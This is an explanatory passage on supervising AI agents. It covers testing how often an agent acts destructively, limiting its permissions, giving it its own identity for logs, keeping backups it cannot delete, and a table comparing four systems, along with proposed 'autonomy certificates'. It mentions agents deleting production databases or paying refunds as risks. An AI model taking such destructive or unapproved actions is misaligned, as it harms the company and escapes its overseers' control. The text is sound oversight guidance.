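To find out how predictable an agent is, a company can give it the same task many times in a copy of the real environment and count how often it does something destructive. If it does nothing destructive in 300 independent runs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. But even at 1 in 100, an agent that does 50 such tasks a week would cause damage about once a fortnight. The real environment may also contain something that the copy lacks.

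A company can set limits on an agent without predicting what the agent will do. The company looks at everything the agent's permissions allow, including those inherited from its user, and identifies the worst possible outcome. If that is the loss of the production database, the company should narrow the permissions before working on the approval screen.

Observing an agent is useful only if someone can understand its actions in time to respond. Giving the agent its own identity makes the log clearer, but reading even a perfect log on Monday won't stop refunds the agent paid on Saturday.

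To undo a deletion, the company needs a backup that the agent can't delete and that someone has practised restoring. Many other actions can't be undone, such as sending a customer's private data to the wrong person.

The table applies these criteria to four systems:

| System | Chooses its own steps? | Predict, bound, observe and undo | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that suggests code | No | It changes nothing until a programmer accepts the suggestion | Review and test the code |
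| Sepsis alert | No | It only produces scores, but staff may not notice a missed case in time | Monitor its accuracy across many patients |
| Coding agent in a disposable copy | Yes | Its steps are hard to predict, but the company can discard the copy | Let it work, then check whatever leaves the copy |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Yes | Its steps are hard to predict, and some may be permanent | Limit its permissions, give it its own identity and require informed approval for permanent actions |

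The last two systems could use the same model and instructions, so a company should classify each use of an AI product separately. Claude Code is a tool when Grigorev asks it to explain an error message, but if he lets it run commands on his live site, he needs the safeguards he would want for a contractor with the same access.

The classification also has to change when the system does. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. They haven't tested the scheme. A small company that doesn't want to wait for an outside body can apply the same rule itself. If someone gives a coding agent a new tool that can alter a database, the company should go through the criteria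 again before the agent uses it.
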